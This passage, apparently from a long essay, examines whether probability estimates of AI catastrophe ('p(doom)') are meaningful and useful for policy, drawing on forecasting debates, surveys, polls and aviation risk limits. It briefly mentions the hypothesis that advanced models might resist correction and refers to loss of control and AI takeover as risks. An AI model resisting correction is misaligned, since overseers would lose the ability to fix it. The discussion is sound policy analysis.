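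Even a very wide range of probabilities can be enough to rank two policies. If one programme would remove a tenth of the danger for $1 billion and another would remove a twentieth for $2 billion, the first is the better buy whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 10%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument for acting without a precise figure. It argues that people should support more research and precautions if they think there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, humanity will develop technology it can't be confident of surviving. That chance is much easier to judge than p(doom), because judging it doesn't require estimating how likely the technology is to kill anyone.

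A wide range of probabilities is less useful for deciding on expensive policies, such as stopping AI development for ten years, because the decision depends heavily on whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%.

### Who has to prove the case

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about policies that restrict what people do. A government has to justify these policies to the people it restricts, whereas nobody has to justify publishing odds for a horse race, because others can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The companies and researchers who would lose from the ban are entitled to an explanation, and a 10% estimate from some experts doesn't provide one.

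Price argues that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the danger of AI aside, and that they need an extremely good argument. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A criminal court would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one, so the prosecution has to prove its case. An emergency room would rather admit many people with harmless chest pain than send home one who is having a heart attack. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, because wrongly dismissing the danger could kill eight billion people.

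The hospital comparison understates the harm of a false alarm. Admitting a healthy patient means an unnecessary night in hospital, while wrongly halting AI for decades could delay medicines that would have saved lives. The court comparison assumes that only the government is imposing something on people. If an AI company imposes a one in ten risk of death on everyone, they are also entitled to an explanation, and the company can't provide one just by citing other experts who said 0.1%.

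The two sides disagree less about inexpensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile across a range of estimates, and Price wants governments to take the danger seriously, which could start with the same policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader reasonably asked how they could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. They may have evidence about particular policies that doesn't depend on the overall probability, but they have promised to make that argument in a later essay.

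They would at least like every forecast to include its reasoning, and research on how experts argue supports this. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

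Koçak and colleagues studied what guests on one podcast said in public, and human coders checked the extracted arguments for only 30 speakers. Still, policymakers can use the finding. A minister who hears "1%" from one adviser and "50%" from another can't do much with the average, but can ask both advisers whether a failure would be recoverable and what evidence would change their minds.

### Waiting for an answer

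Philip Tetlock dealt with experts' vague forecasts by making them define the event precisely, then setting a deadline and waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026) calls this "not wholly satisfactory" if the event is the death of all humans. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who said 10% can reply that they expected survival all along.

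FRI's Automatic AI Risks Outlook covers AI disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Harford reports that its forecasts put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones, which people can observe, though nobody has established how the two are related.

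Harford also doubts that a correct number would help much. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10% still wouldn't know whether to spend on screening DNA orders or on inspecting AI companies.

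Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further and argues that p(doom) expresses only how strongly the speaker believes something and is not a claim about the world. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before they were six. If he had doubled the figure, people could have found the mistake by checking the next year's records. There is no comparable way to correct someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 30% instead of 15%.

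Calling the number a personal belief doesn't remove the reference class problem either. Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. Before people can decide how strongly to believe that an AI catastrophe will happen, they have to decide whether it is more like a new technology going wrong or a more intelligent species arriving.

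But reports of belief can be informative. If the engineer who designed a bridge says she wouldn't drive across it, she is reporting a belief, but drivers would be wise to turn round because she knows things about the bridge that they don't. Hubinger presented his figure as a belief too, writing "I personally think". How informative it is depends on how much he knows that outsiders don't. He has presumably seen much more evidence about how today's models behave than about the superintelligence he is worried about. His opinion should therefore count for more on whether current safety methods fail than on the chance of extinction.

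Cosmos Institute wants AI researchers to make claims that could be proven wrong, such as that models above a certain level of ability will resist correction. It also points out that institutions often act under uncertainty without a headline probability, by funding several approaches at once, starting with the cheapest reversible measures and requiring visible progress before they commit more money. This is sensible advice, but institutions still need rough probabilities to decide which risks deserve this treatment, for example that AI does and an alien invasion doesn't.

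### What audiences do with the warnings

Much of this dispute depends on how people react to the numbers, and there is surprisingly little evidence about that.

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for about 13 more. In identical surveys before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

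The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. People chose from ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range.

| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
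|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

About 180 people attended, and the results cover the 89 whose answers Kestin and Soares could match. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and those who answered twice may have been the most engaged. There was no control group, such as people who heard a talk by a sceptic or no talk at all. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and guessed what the survey was for.

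The study suggests that newcomers' estimates are easy to move. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The study can't show whether the new estimates were better than the old ones. The estimates are also conditional on nobody intervening, so someone could answer 70% and still think the real danger is much lower because they expect governments to step in.

Critics often worry that these warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines about existential danger, some about present harms, and some about benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines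 in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines also rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the headlines distracted them from those harms. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and every group in it considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

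This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a small regulator can't investigate two problems as easily as a voter can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

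Warnings of extinction may also do little to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and can't connect an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. Most of the team work for campaigning or policy organisations and wanted to find out what mobilises people. A message about children could win more support without teaching people how likely a catastrophe is.

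### What the polls measure

In October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults, with a margin of error of about three points. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 53% called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Other polls have asked about worry or priorities instead:

| When | Question about AI | Answer |
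|---|---|---|
| 2023 | How concerned are you that it will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority? | 70% agree |
| Late 2024 | How concerned are you that it will end the human race? | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | How likely is it to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |

The first result comes from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, and the third from a much smaller one described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov found that concern rose again between March and June 2025. The 36% and 53% in the last two rows can't be compared directly, because the question changed from how people feel to what they expect.

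The 53% is also hard to compare with any expert's estimate. The statement had no time limit, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in a thousand years could agree with it. "Somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 60% to another. When FRI asked members of the public for a number in 2022, the median was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. Those respondents were all college graduates and answered three years earlier, so part of the gap may be a real difference in opinion. But much of it probably comes from asking for a word in one case and a percentage with a deadline in the other.

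No published experiment seems to have varied the probability, the time window or the number format in a warning about AI while keeping the rest the same. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger, Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme, and the Harvard audience all heard the same talk. The best evidence on formats comes from research on floods, volcanoes and earthquakes, where people often misread the time window and react more strongly to a risk stated over many years.

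The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could randomly tell some people that an expert sees "a 10% chance within ten years", others "about a 1% chance each year", and others just "a 10% chance". They could then ask what the expert meant, how likely a catastrophe is by 2030, and which policies people would support. Another group could read the first version with an added sentence explaining that the figure is a personal judgement and that other experts give much lower ones. If that sentence changed people's answers a lot, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that the number alone carries false authority, and including such a sentence might be an easy remedy.

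### Likelihood in official documents

More than 30 governments support the International AI Safety Report, the best-known official assessment of AI's dangers. The 2026 edition describes the likelihood of losing control of AI in words, without endorsing a percentage, and explains that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

Saying only that experts disagree, without giving a number, is honest and leaves journalists nothing to misquote. But a minister who reads this can't tell whether the experts' estimates range from 1% to 2% or from one in a million to 50%. Publishing the range of estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for its panels, would be more informative, along with the event and time period each estimate covers.

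Regulators of older technologies set numerical limits. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No regulator or leading developer appears to have set a maximum acceptable probability for an AI catastrophe. A California law that took effect in January 2026 defines catastrophic risk partly by severity (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but doesn't give a maximum probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define for themselves what level of risk they will accept. The large AI companies mostly tie their safeguards to what a model can do, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.

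Capability thresholds are a reasonable place to start because a capability is much easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe. But a company that adds safeguards once a model can help make a weapon still has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough, and two companies could use the same threshold while accepting very different chances of disaster.

Price proposes roughly one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He takes the figure from commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights take off every day and he assumes about three serious accidents a year. That is a risk per flight, and he doesn't say what the equivalent unit should be for AI. If it is a year, then Hubinger's minimum, spread evenly over ten years, is about 100,000 times the limit. If it is the release of a new model, and companies release 50 such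 models a year, the limit allows 50 times as much risk each year as it would if the unit were a year.

A limit is also useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle on each launch. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance at about one in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million flights without a serious accident, or ten months of flights by the world's airlines, to show that the rate is below one in 10 million.
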